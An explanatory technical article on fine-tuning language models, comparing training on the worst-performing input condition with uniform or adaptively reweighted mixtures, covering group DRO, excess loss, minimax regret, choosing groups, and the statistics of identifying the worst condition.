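# Fine-Tuning Language Models on the Worst Condition or on a Mixture of All Conditions

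## Average performance, worst-case performance and what fine-tuning can target

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions or following instructions. After fine-tuning, most models handle some kinds of input well and others badly. To improve the weak areas, developers can fine-tune on the kind of input the model handles worst, on a mixture of all kinds, or on a mixture whose proportions change during training. Few studies have compared these choices directly.

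### Fine-tuning and loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are bad. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ that the developers want, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, given the prompt and the response so far. Less probable tokens add more to the loss. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6.

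Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a full-sized copy of the model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common method that needs less memory and storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns and a correction of rank 4, this means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for practitioners, cites later work at Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. Both methods require a choice of training data.

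### Conditions, groups and two objectives

A condition is a way the input can vary while the task stays the same, such as in prompt layout, language or dialect, noise level, or length. A group is a named subset of the data on which performance is measured separately. It may be a single condition, a topic, a population of users or a level of difficulty.

Suppose a model answers 90, 85 and 50 per cent of questions correctly under three prompt formats. Its average across the formats is 75 per cent, but it fails half the time for users of the third format. That format is the worst group, and 50 per cent is the worst-group accuracy. If only a tenth of users write in that format and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average over users rises to about 84 per cent, even though accuracy on each format is unchanged.

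Real models show gaps of this size. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones without changing their content. GLM4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, solved 47.7% of them as multiple choice, 62.6% as true/false, 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank and 26.6% as open-ended questions. It solved 76.7% in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Guessing explains some of the difference between formats, because random guesses get half of the true/false items right but almost none of the fill-in-the-blank ones. The format with the lowest raw accuracy therefore may not be the one where the model's knowledge is weakest.

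Ordinary training targets the average. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$, and $p_g$ for that group's share of the training data, with $m$ groups in all. The average objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} p_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

In words: find the weights that make the overall loss smallest, counting each group in proportion to its size. A rare group can do terribly here at little cost. The worst-group objective is

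$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The minimax solution is the candidate model with the lowest loss on its worst group, meaning the group where that model's loss is highest.

This second formula covers more than it seems to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from a broader demand, that the model should do well on any test set one could make by mixing the groups in any proportions $q_g$. They then show that the broad demand and the narrow one coincide:

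$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \, L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

The three formats show why, using error rates of 10, 15 and 50 per cent in place of losses. A test set with 40, 40 and 20 per cent of each has an error rate of 20 per cent. Increasing the third format's share raises the error rate, which reaches 50 per cent when the test set contains only that format. No mixture can have a higher error rate, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest entry. Limiting the model's error on its worst group therefore limits its error on every mixture of the groups.

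The equation holds for one fixed model, but training changes the model, so the equation does not justify training on the worst group alone. If fine-tuning on the third format raised its score to 80 per cent while the first format's score fell from 90 to 60, the first format would become the worst group, and the minimax problem would still be unsolved.

### Where the worst-group objective came from

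Robust optimisation is a branch of operations research that deals with making decisions that work well across a range of uncertain circumstances. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) studied the case where a probability distribution is uncertain, and this field is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to language models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, while one trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43. Their robust method sorted the sentences into topics and gave more weight to the topics on which the model did worst, which lowered the mixture-trained model's perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

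They also ran into a problem with raw loss, because some text is inherently harder to predict. A method that targets the highest loss will focus on long news stories even when the model has little left to learn from them. They therefore subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the loss that a good model of that topic would reach. The remainder, called the excess loss, is an estimate of how much further training can reduce the loss.

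Sagawa and colleagues applied the approach to large pretrained networks, with groups that the researchers define in advance. In their experiments, this method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), worked reliably only with strong regularisation, meaning measures that keep a network from memorising its training data.

### What to train on

A uniform mixture draws equally from every condition. It is the average objective with all the shares $p_g$ equal, so it differs from ordinary training when some conditions are rarer than others in the data.

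Hardest-only training means fine-tuning only on data from the worst condition or only on the hardest examples. Its success on the remaining conditions depends on transfer, the improvement or decline in performance on one condition that comes from training on another.

Adaptive reweighting trains on every group and raises the weight of those with high current loss. If a low-weight group's loss becomes high, its weight goes up again.

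Group DRO is a form of adaptive reweighting. It tries to lower the maximum loss over single groups, which is presumably why people often classify it as hardest-only training, but it does not discard the other groups' data. A good result for group DRO is therefore not evidence that one could have trained without the easier groups.

A similar mistake is possible with studies of prompt templates, the fixed wording and layout around a question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) distinguishes single-template fine-tuning, which renders each dataset in one template, from multi-template fine-tuning, which renders the same examples in several. Single-template training is hardest-only training only if researchers choose the template on which the model does worst, which they usually don't.

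### What "hardest" can mean

Researchers use "hardest" to mean at least three things. The first is the worst condition, which is the format, dialect or noise level under which average performance is lowest. The second is individual examples with high loss or a low pass rate (the share of the model's sampled answers to one problem that are correct), whatever condition they appear in. The third is inputs found by searching for failures. For example, the benchmark *PromptRobust* (2023) uses attack methods to generate prompts with typos, synonyms and changes of style that cause the model to make errors.

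Sadrieh tested four models and found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variability in performance on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, so a wording that hurts performance on one question helps on another. Training on the worst template would then include many questions the model answers easily in that template, and miss many that it fails in others.

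Training on the hardest examples can reinforce errors in the data. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy corpus of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical. If the method can select any sentences, it raises the probability of the ungrammatical one, because that sentence has the highest loss. Restricting the worst case to topics avoids this, because a topic is mostly made of valid text. A result about conditions may well not hold for individual examples, where high loss can simply mean bad data.

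The inputs found by an adversarial search depend on the search method, and especially on the model it was run against. The search does not measure how often real users would send such inputs. Training on them may help against the same kind of attack without improving the model's performance on a dialect.

### Do current models still have weak conditions?

Language models do perform differently when the same request is phrased differently, though the measured gap has shrunk and some of it did not come from the models. In an early study, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared phrasings of user queries that mean the same thing. They found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst performance of Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst was 9.38%. They also found no reliable way to tell in advance which phrasing would be the worst.

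Later models vary less with prompt format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) varied only details such as spacing, capitalisation and the style of option labels. Averaged over ten tasks, the spread between the best and worst formats was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models. It was 4.5 points for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, although on individual tasks their spread could still be 8 to 10 points. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models and in those with supervised fine-tuning. It measured how the influence of word combinations in the question shifts when the template changes, and many of these influences shifted even when the answer stayed the same.

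The most serious objection concerns scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on 12 templates and scored the answers in two ways. Under conventional automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Much of the apparent weakness came from scoring rules too rigid to recognise a correct answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that, across 140,000 generations from four models, whether a program could parse the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between formats.

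An unparseable answer is still a real failure when software has to read the model's output. In Hua and colleagues' human check, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for only 73% of the sampled questions. The average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which fits what Sadrieh found.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models on simple tasks, using families of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model had to answer all four prompts correctly in four runs each, the average dropped to 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time, so the failures must cluster in particular families. The 85.8% figure combines the effects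 of changing the prompt and repeating it, and the study kept only prompts on which at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. The figure therefore describes inputs found by searching, and is little evidence about any one condition.

A condition that seems likely to be weak may also turn out not to be. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, poorly educated and dialectal ones, while keeping the medical facts the same. For each of five frontier models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, diagnostic accuracy varied by less than 3 points across the styles. The models received each case all at once, so the test can't rule out an effect in conversation, where the way a patient talks may change which facts come up. But with a complete written record, fine-tuning one of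 these models for dialect would have almost no accuracy gap to close.

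## How to define the conditions and find the worst one

To find the condition where a model performs worst, developers divide the inputs into groups, score the model on each group and look for the lowest score. Poorly chosen groups can hide the cause of the failures, and if the test set is small, the wrong group can score lowest by chance.

### Ways to divide the inputs

The simplest way to define the conditions is by known attributes, such as the prompt format, language, length or source of the text. Researchers who create the conditions themselves, by rewriting the same questions, know which condition each input belongs to. For text from real users, they usually rely on metadata or on a classifier's predictions, for example of the dialect, and both contain errors.

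For tasks with a fixed set of answers, it often helps to define groups by both the attribute and the correct label. Suppose that 90 of 100 emails with a link are spam, and a filter flags every email with a link. The filter is 90 per cent accurate on emails with links, but it is wrong about all ten legitimate ones. This failure shows up only when legitimate emails with links are a separate group.

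If nobody has recorded useful attributes, developers can build groups from the model's errors. But the examples with high loss may be bad data. When Oren and colleagues let their method select any sentences instead of whole topics, perplexity on reviews rose above 80, nearly twice that of ordinary training.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) partly solves this problem. It trains a second network to find groups on which the main model does badly, using only simple features of the input, such as the background of an image. Randomly mislabelled examples share no simple feature, so the network can't group them. This restriction would not help with systematic errors, for instance if one annotator mislabelled every question in a particular dialect.

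Another option is to group examples by their gradients, the directions in which each example would move the model's parameters. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that texts people consider similar can affect training differently, while texts from supposedly different domains can have the same effect. Most methods still keep the human categories fixed and adjust only how much weight each category gets, so they cannot separate different kinds of text within a category.

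The right division also depends on the goal. Qiao and Peng (2023) point out in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the worst group in the training data is not necessarily the one most closely related to unseen data. A developer preparing for new conditions may therefore care about a different group than a developer fixing a known weakness.

### What goes wrong with a bad division

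In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 image and text classifiers to test how much it matters how the data is divided into subgroups. They started from a real case, a model that diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had used as signs of disease and which were more common in one sex than the other.

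The researchers recreated this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that patients with a pacemaker usually had the disease and patients without one usually did not. This pattern held for 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. It held for only half of the images in the test set, so a model that relied on pacemakers would do badly on it.

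On validation data with the same bias as the training data, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker, so anyone who chose groups by the largest gap would have chosen sex. On the balanced test set, however, the gap was 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 points for pacemakers.

Alloula and colleagues then trained with different groupings, using group DRO and resampling (drawing equally from every group). The table gives averages over both methods and all four datasets. The "visible attribute" is the one with the obvious gap, such as sex, and the "shortcut" is the feature the model wrongly relies on, such as the pacemaker. Every row gives accuracy on the groups formed by the visible attribute.

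| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Visible attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Visible attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Visible attribute, shortcut and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by sex and its counterparts worked no better than grouping at random. Both scored about a point below ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs. Including the shortcut in the groups brought gains of seven to nine points, which is more than that variation. Balancing the data by pacemaker and disease thus helped the worse-off sex far more than balancing it by sex. Groups that combined sex, pacemaker and disease did best, though their lead of 1.3 points is within the variation between runs.

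At least 80% of the images of each sex follow the pacemaker pattern, so at least 80% of any mixture of the two sexes does too. Reweighting the four combinations of pacemaker and disease can reduce that share to half. But the two sexes are unevenly spread over those combinations, and correcting that requires groups defined by sex as well as by pacemaker and disease.

The researchers knew what the shortcut was because they had built it in, but a developer usually doesn't know what the shortcut is. The researchers also studied classifiers and only one kind of bias, so the results are little evidence of how often this happens when fine-tuning language models. Still, they are good evidence that a performance gap between two groups is not enough reason to train on those groups.

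Groups can also be too coarse. Alloula and colleagues cite work in which the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four broad ethnic categories than between them. In their own experiments, finer groups did little harm. Splitting each shortcut-and-label group randomly in two left worst-group accuracy at 77.8%. Performance began to fall only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, and with half of them wrong, worst-group accuracy was still 74.1%, higher than with ordinary training.

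When the groups are divided very finely, a robust method can put all its weight on a few bad examples. Each group also has fewer test items, so its score is less certain. Cutting the number of items to a quarter doubles the margin of error.

### The worst condition is an estimate

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent in one condition and 72 per cent in another, and a developer tests each on 200 separate questions. The standard error of the difference, its typical random variation, is

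$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

The standard error is 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the true difference. If the developer breaks ties at random, the test will put the conditions in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 5,000 questions per condition, the standard error falls to 0.9 points and the chance of a wrong order falls to about 1.4 per cent.

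The more conditions a developer tests, the more the lowest score tends to understate that condition's true accuracy. If ten conditions all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and each is tested on its own 200 questions, the lowest of the ten scores will be around 65 per cent on average. The developer could mistake the lowest-scoring condition for a weak one, train on it, and then credit the training when the score returns to around 70 per cent on a new test.

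The experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a worst-case score depends strongly on the number of phrasings tested. They took the lowest score for each query and averaged these scores over all queries. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the result was 29.2% with one phrasing per query, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of phrasings. The worst phrasing could also be different for every query, so the 9.4% does not describe any single way of writing prompts.

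Using the same questions in every condition reduces the noise. Some questions are harder than others, and with separate questions one condition may get the harder set by chance. With shared questions, only those that the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other affect the difference. If $b$ and $c$ are the shares of questions that the model gets right only in the first or only in the second condition, the standard error with $n$ questions is

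$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, suppose the model answers 4 per cent of the questions correctly only in the weaker condition and 6 per cent only in the stronger one. With 200 shared questions, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 4.5, and the chance of ranking the two conditions in the wrong order falls from a third to about 19 per cent. With separate questions, each condition would need about 830 to give the same precision.

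Using the same questions in both conditions helps more when the results match more often. If success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other, the results would differ on about 41 per cent of questions, and sharing questions would not help. Researchers can share questions only when they can rewrite a question from one condition into the other. They can do this for prompt formats and typos, but not for two groups of users who ask about different things.

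### The worst condition depends on the model and the moment

Developers can't safely assume that the worst condition for another model is also the worst for theirs. Cao and colleagues compared eleven phrasings of each query across seven models. The three Llama models had the same worst phrasing for only 2% of queries, and the two Gemma models for 13%. By chance, these rates would be about 1% and 9%.

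They also measured agreement on the full ranking of phrasings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.44 for the three Llama models, 0.55 for the two Gemma models and 0.24 for all seven models, and they called the agreement within each family moderate. But random rankings would give an average W of 0.33 for three models and 0.5 for two. The average correlation between pairs of models was only about 0.16 for Llama, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.11 for all seven. A single query is a small sample, so some of the disagreement is presumably noise. Either way, one model's worst phrasing was little use for predicting another's.

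The worst group can also change during training. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, tracked which of several data sources had the highest loss or lowest reward, after smoothing out some short-term variation. In supervised fine-tuning, the worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps. It changed 31 times in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and 20 times in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own answers. The counts ranged from 0 to 124 across experiments.

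Many of these changes are probably noise between sources with nearly equal scores, but at least one was a real reversal. Early in a reinforcement learning run, the model earned higher rewards on Arc, a set of grid puzzles, than on Countdown, an arithmetic game. Later it did worse on Arc. Although these sources are different tasks rather than conditions of one task, the ranking of conditions could also reverse. A developer who measured only once would then keep training on a condition that was no longer the worst.

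### Telling a hard condition from a hopeless one

A low score can mean that the model has a lot to learn, or that no model could score much higher. Suppose a model gets 76 per cent on scanned documents and 80 per cent on clean text, but 20 per cent of the answer keys for the scanned documents are wrong. A perfect model would score 80 per cent on the scans and 100 per cent on the clean text. The model scores lower on the scans, but it can improve by only 4 points there, compared with 20 on the clean text.

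Loss is ambiguous in the same way. Zhang (2026) notes in *DomainPilot* that a high loss on an example can come from noise, difficulty, unfamiliar but useful content, or the instability of very short texts, and that these causes cannot be distinguished from the loss alone. Averaging over a group removes some of the random variation, but it does not help if the whole group is noisy or impossible, for example if scanning has destroyed the words needed to answer.

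Excess loss tries to separate the two. With a good model as the reference, it is

$$E_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - L_g(\text{reference})$$

If a model has a loss of 2.0 on noisy transcripts and 1.2 on legal questions, the transcripts are the worse condition by raw loss. But if a reference model reaches 1.9 on the transcripts and 0.6 on the legal questions, the first model's excess loss over the reference is 0.1 on the transcripts and 0.6 on the legal questions, so the legal questions have more room for improvement.

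Oren and colleagues used a simple reference, a bigram model for each topic, which predicts each word from the one before it. The reference losses could be wrong as long as they were off by the same amount for every topic, because that leaves the order of the topics unchanged. Without the reference, their method did poorly on reviews because it concentrated on newswire.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) applied excess loss to pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. They trained a small reference model, then trained a second model of the same size while raising the weight of domains with high excess loss. They averaged the domain weights over that second run and used them to set the data mixture for a much larger model. Replacing excess loss with the second model's raw loss, which favours the hardest domains, gave a smaller gain in accuracy on later tasks. Favouring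 the domains that were easiest for the reference model also did worse than using excess loss. Both alternatives still trained on every domain, so neither was training on the hardest domain alone.

The result depends on the reference model. On one dataset, Xie and colleagues started with a reference model trained on equal shares of every domain, and the final model was only about as accurate as the baseline. When they trained a new reference model on the resulting mixture and repeated the procedure, the share of conversations in the mixture rose from 10% to 22%, and the final model matched one whose mixture other researchers had tuned using the test tasks.

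Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, put the idea in a more general form. Regret is a model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that group:

$$\text{Regret}_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

Minimax regret chooses the model whose largest regret is as small as possible. Excess loss is a practical estimate of regret that uses a reference in place of the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for a large language model.

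Their example has two groups of numbers and two models that each make one fixed guess, with squared error as the loss. In the steady group, the number is always 0.1. In the noisy group, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the ideal guess of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

| Model's guess | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Regret, steady group | Regret, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
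| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Minimising the largest loss selects the guess of 0.6, whose largest loss is 0.26, over the guess of 0.3, whose largest loss is 0.29. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 but raises it on the steady group by 0.21. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

Minimax regret can also choose the worse model, as Agarwal and Zhang show with another example. Suppose the best achievable losses on two groups are 0 and 0.40. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and another has 0.51 and 0.40. Their largest regrets are 0.50 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the first model, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first group and 0.50 higher on the second. Minimising the largest loss picks the second model, which seems clearly better. Regret can fail in this way when the model with the lowest loss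 on one group does badly on all the others, so a reference trained on one condition alone may set a target that no shared model can reach.

Excess loss is still in use for fine-tuning, though its advantage over raw loss is not clear. AutoMixAlign, a method from 2025, trains a specialist model on each data source and uses its loss as the reference. Zang and colleagues compared it with their own method, which follows raw loss and needs no specialists. In preference training of Qwen2.5-3B, the better version of AutoMixAlign reached 80.3% accuracy on its worst source, against 79.3% for the raw-loss method and 76.8% for uniform sampling. For Llama3.2-3B, the figures were 77.4%, 77.4% and 73.8%. The two methods also choose their data differently, so this isn't a clean test of the signals. (Zang and colleagues use "regret" for something else, the gap between the model's worst loss during training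 and the best achievable worst loss.)

Zhang avoids a reference model by fitting a curve to each domain's loss during fine-tuning and estimating the level at which it would flatten out. The curves explained only 18% to 64% of the variation in loss, which makes these estimates very uncertain.

### What to record before training

The basic record is the model's score in each condition, with the number of questions and the number of conditions tested. If the conditions share questions, the record should also include the result for every question in each condition, because averages do not show how often the result for a question differs between two conditions.

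Each score needs a confidence interval. For an accuracy of 70 per cent, a 95 per cent interval extends about 6 points either side with 200 questions and 1.3 points with 5,000. When two conditions are tested on the same questions, the interval on the difference between their scores is more useful than the two separate intervals. If the data don't show which of the lowest two or three conditions is worst, the developer should treat them all as candidates. Scoring the candidates again on fresh questions removes the bias from picking the lowest results.

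Someone should also check a random sample of labels in each condition. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the model scores 80 per cent, up to a quarter of its apparent failures may be labelling errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent.

The last entry is a reference score for each condition. It can come from a larger model, human experts, or a copy of the model fine-tuned on that condition and tested on held-out questions. Every condition should have the same kind of reference, because a strong reference on one and a weak one on another would create a false difference in headroom.

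## When training on the worst condition alone can beat a mixture

Fine-tuning on the worst condition alone gives the lowest possible worst-group loss if that condition still has the highest loss after the model has learned it as well as it can. This can happen because training on the hard condition also teaches the model everything it needs for the easier ones. It can also happen because the data for the hard condition are so noisy that no model could do well on them, and then performance on the easier conditions may get much worse for a small gain on the hard one.

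### When the worst condition is enough

Call the worst condition B, and let $\theta_B$ be a model whose loss on B is the lowest that any available model can reach. If no other group has a higher loss than B at $\theta_B$, then $\theta_B$ is a minimax solution. To prove this, compare it with any other model $\theta$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_g L_g(\theta) &\ge L_B(\theta) \\
&\ge L_B(\theta_B) \\
&= \max_g L_g(\theta_B)
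\end{aligned}$$

Any model's largest loss across conditions is at least its loss on B, which is at least the lowest reachable loss on B. That lowest loss is the largest loss of $\theta_B$, so no model's largest loss can be lower than that of $\theta_B$. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, so it applies to neural networks too.

The result also holds approximately. If training gets within 0.02 of the lowest reachable loss on B, and no other group's loss ends up more than 0.01 above B's, the model's largest loss is within 0.03 of the lowest value it could reach.

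This condition concerns the losses after training, so B being the worst group at the start is not enough. Training only on B also does not always produce the best model for B. With a few hundred examples of B, data from the other groups can reduce overfitting and improve results on new B inputs. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, suggest estimating the best performance on a small group by training on a mixture, with the weight of the other groups tuned to help that group. If the best weight is well above zero, training only on B gives worse results than the mixture, even on B.

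Conversely, the B-only model is not a minimax solution if some other group A has the highest loss after training and a small change to the weights would lower that loss. A small enough change would raise the loss on B only slightly, so the largest loss would fall. The B-only model may still be better than the particular mixture it was compared with.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single adjustable number $t$ and two groups with these losses:

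$$A(t) = (t-1)^2, \qquad B(t) = (t+1)^2 + b$$

The loss on A is lowest at $t = 1$ and the loss on B at $t = -1$, so the groups conflict. The constant $b$ is the part of B's loss that training cannot remove. If a share $w$ of the training data comes from B, training ends at $t = 1 - 2w$, which is $-1$ for B-only training and 0 for an equal mixture.

| $b$ | B-only training: A, B | Equal mixture: A, B | Minimax solution: A, B | Share of B that reaches it |
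|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2.25, 2.25 | 75% |
| 3.5 | 4, 3.5 | 1, 4.5 | 3.52, 3.52 | 94% |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 6 | 4, 5 | 100% |

With $b = 0$, the equal mixture is best. Training only on B removes B's loss but makes A the worst group, with a loss of 4. With $b = 2$, the best value is $t = -0.5$, which requires a mixture with 75 per cent B.

With $b = 5$, B still has the higher loss at $t = -1$, so the sufficient condition holds. B-only training has a worst-group loss of 5, compared with 6 for the equal mixture, but its average loss over the two groups is higher, at 4.5 compared with 3.5.

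The two losses are equal at $t = -b/4$, so the best share of B is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b}{8}$ until $b$ reaches 4. B-only training is the minimax choice when $b \ge 4$, but it already beats the equal mixture once $b$ exceeds 3. With $b = 3.5$, B-only training beats the equal mixture by half a point, and a mixture with 6 per cent A beats both. If an experiment compares hardest-only training only with a uniform mixture, hardest-only training may win even though a little data from the other conditions would have improved the worst case further.

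### Winning because the loss cannot fall

In the last row of the table, B-only training beats the equal mixture because of the constant $b$. It lowers B's loss from 6 to 5 but raises A's from 1 to 4. If $b$ comes from wrong labels or unreadable inputs, this is usually a bad trade.

Słowik and Bottou warn of the same trade-off with images from bad cameras. Performance on every other group can become almost as bad as on the deficient one, and fixing the cameras is the better remedy.

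Training on the worst condition alone can give a lower worst-case cross-entropy loss than training on a mixture, even when accuracy is the same. Suppose two groups of users send the same yes/no question, with nothing in the prompt to identify the group. The recorded answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A model trained only on B learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.6, and its loss is 0.55 on A and 0.67 on B. A model trained on an equal mixture gives it 0.75, and its losses are 0.40 and 0.73. B-only training is therefore the minimax choice. Both models would answer "yes" to everyone and be right equally often, but the B-only model is more underconfident about group A.

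Minimax regret subtracts the unavoidable part of each group's loss, which changes the answer in the quadratic example. There, $B - b$ is always $(t+1)^2$, so the equal mixture minimizes the largest regret for every $b$. Słowik and Bottou also recommend minimax regret, measured from each group's best loss in isolation.

There is also a case for using the raw loss when it measures actual harm, because the people in group B suffer that harm whether or not a better model was possible. A developer might then accept a higher loss on A to reduce the loss on B. But that requires a judgement about whose errors matter more, which the developer should make knowingly and not treat as decided because B scores worst.

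### Better reasons to train on the worst condition

A better reason is that the hard condition requires the skills that the easy ones need. To answer a question full of typing errors, a model has to work out the intended words and then answer the question. Clean questions need only the second skill. Training on the noisy questions could therefore improve both conditions, while training on clean ones would not teach the model to handle typing errors. In the example, the losses on A and B would be lowest at nearly the same $t$, so choosing the best $t$ for one would sacrifice little on the other.

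If this explanation is right, B-only training should improve the easy conditions about as much as training on them directly. B-only training could fail if the noisy data lacked something the clean data have, such as long questions or a particular topic.

Training on only the hardest condition can also work better when the number of training examples is fixed and the model already does well on the easy conditions. With 10,000 examples and five conditions, a uniform mixture contains only 2,000 examples of B. If the model already gets nearly everything right in the other four, the remaining 8,000 examples have a loss close to zero and barely change the weights. Using all 10,000 examples for B gives five times as much useful data.

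If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as the budget grows. With 50,000 examples, the uniform mixture would contain 10,000 from B, as many as the smaller B-only run. The easy conditions should also stay solved without further training, but the model may get worse on them when it trains only on B. In a mixture, examples from the easy conditions have little effect while the model does well on them, but if it starts to get worse, their loss rises and training on them corrects the decline.

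### What a pilot can show

A useful pilot consists of three short runs from the same starting model, with equal numbers of examples. One uses B alone, one uses the other conditions alone, and one uses a uniform mixture. The developer measures the loss on held-out questions from every condition before and after each run.

Suppose the loss on clean text starts at 0.60 and falls to 0.40 after training on clean text. If training only on the hard condition lowers it to 0.42, the hard condition probably contains the skills the easy one needs. If the loss stays at 0.60 or rises, that explanation is wrong.

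If wasted budget is the reason, loss on the easy conditions should hardly change in any of the runs, while loss on B should still be falling when the mixture run ends. The developer can then extend the mixture run until it has used as many B examples as the B-only run. If it catches up on B, the other data only used up budget. If it stays behind, something else is wrong, possibly conflicting gradients, where examples from different conditions push the weights in opposite directions.

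If B's data is noisy, by contrast, B hardly improves even in the B-only run, and the other conditions may get worse. A short run can look the same if the learning rate is too low or the skill takes long to learn, so someone should check the labels before concluding that the data is noisy. In reinforcement learning, B may also fail to improve because the model never succeeds on it and so gets no reward to learn from.

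The B-only run also gives an estimate of the lowest loss reachable on B. No shared model can have a worst-group loss below that minimum. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to decide whether the best result for each group in isolation is acceptable before trying robust training. If it isn't, reweighting will not help, and they need better data or a different model.

### Does some fixed mixture always work?

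B alone and the equal mixture are two of the possible fixed mixtures. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, some fixed mixture leads to the minimax solution. A loss is convex if a weighted average of any two models' parameters never has a higher loss than the same weighted average of their losses. Both curves in the quadratic example are convex.

Their Proposition 1 assumes a continuous, convex loss, and sets of models and mixtures that are convex and compact, which here means closed and bounded. Then for every minimax solution $\theta^*$ there is a mixture on which $\theta^*$ has the lowest average loss. The proof treats training as a game. One player picks the model to lower the loss, the other picks the mixture to raise it, and under these assumptions it does not matter who moves first:

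$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_q \min_\theta \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

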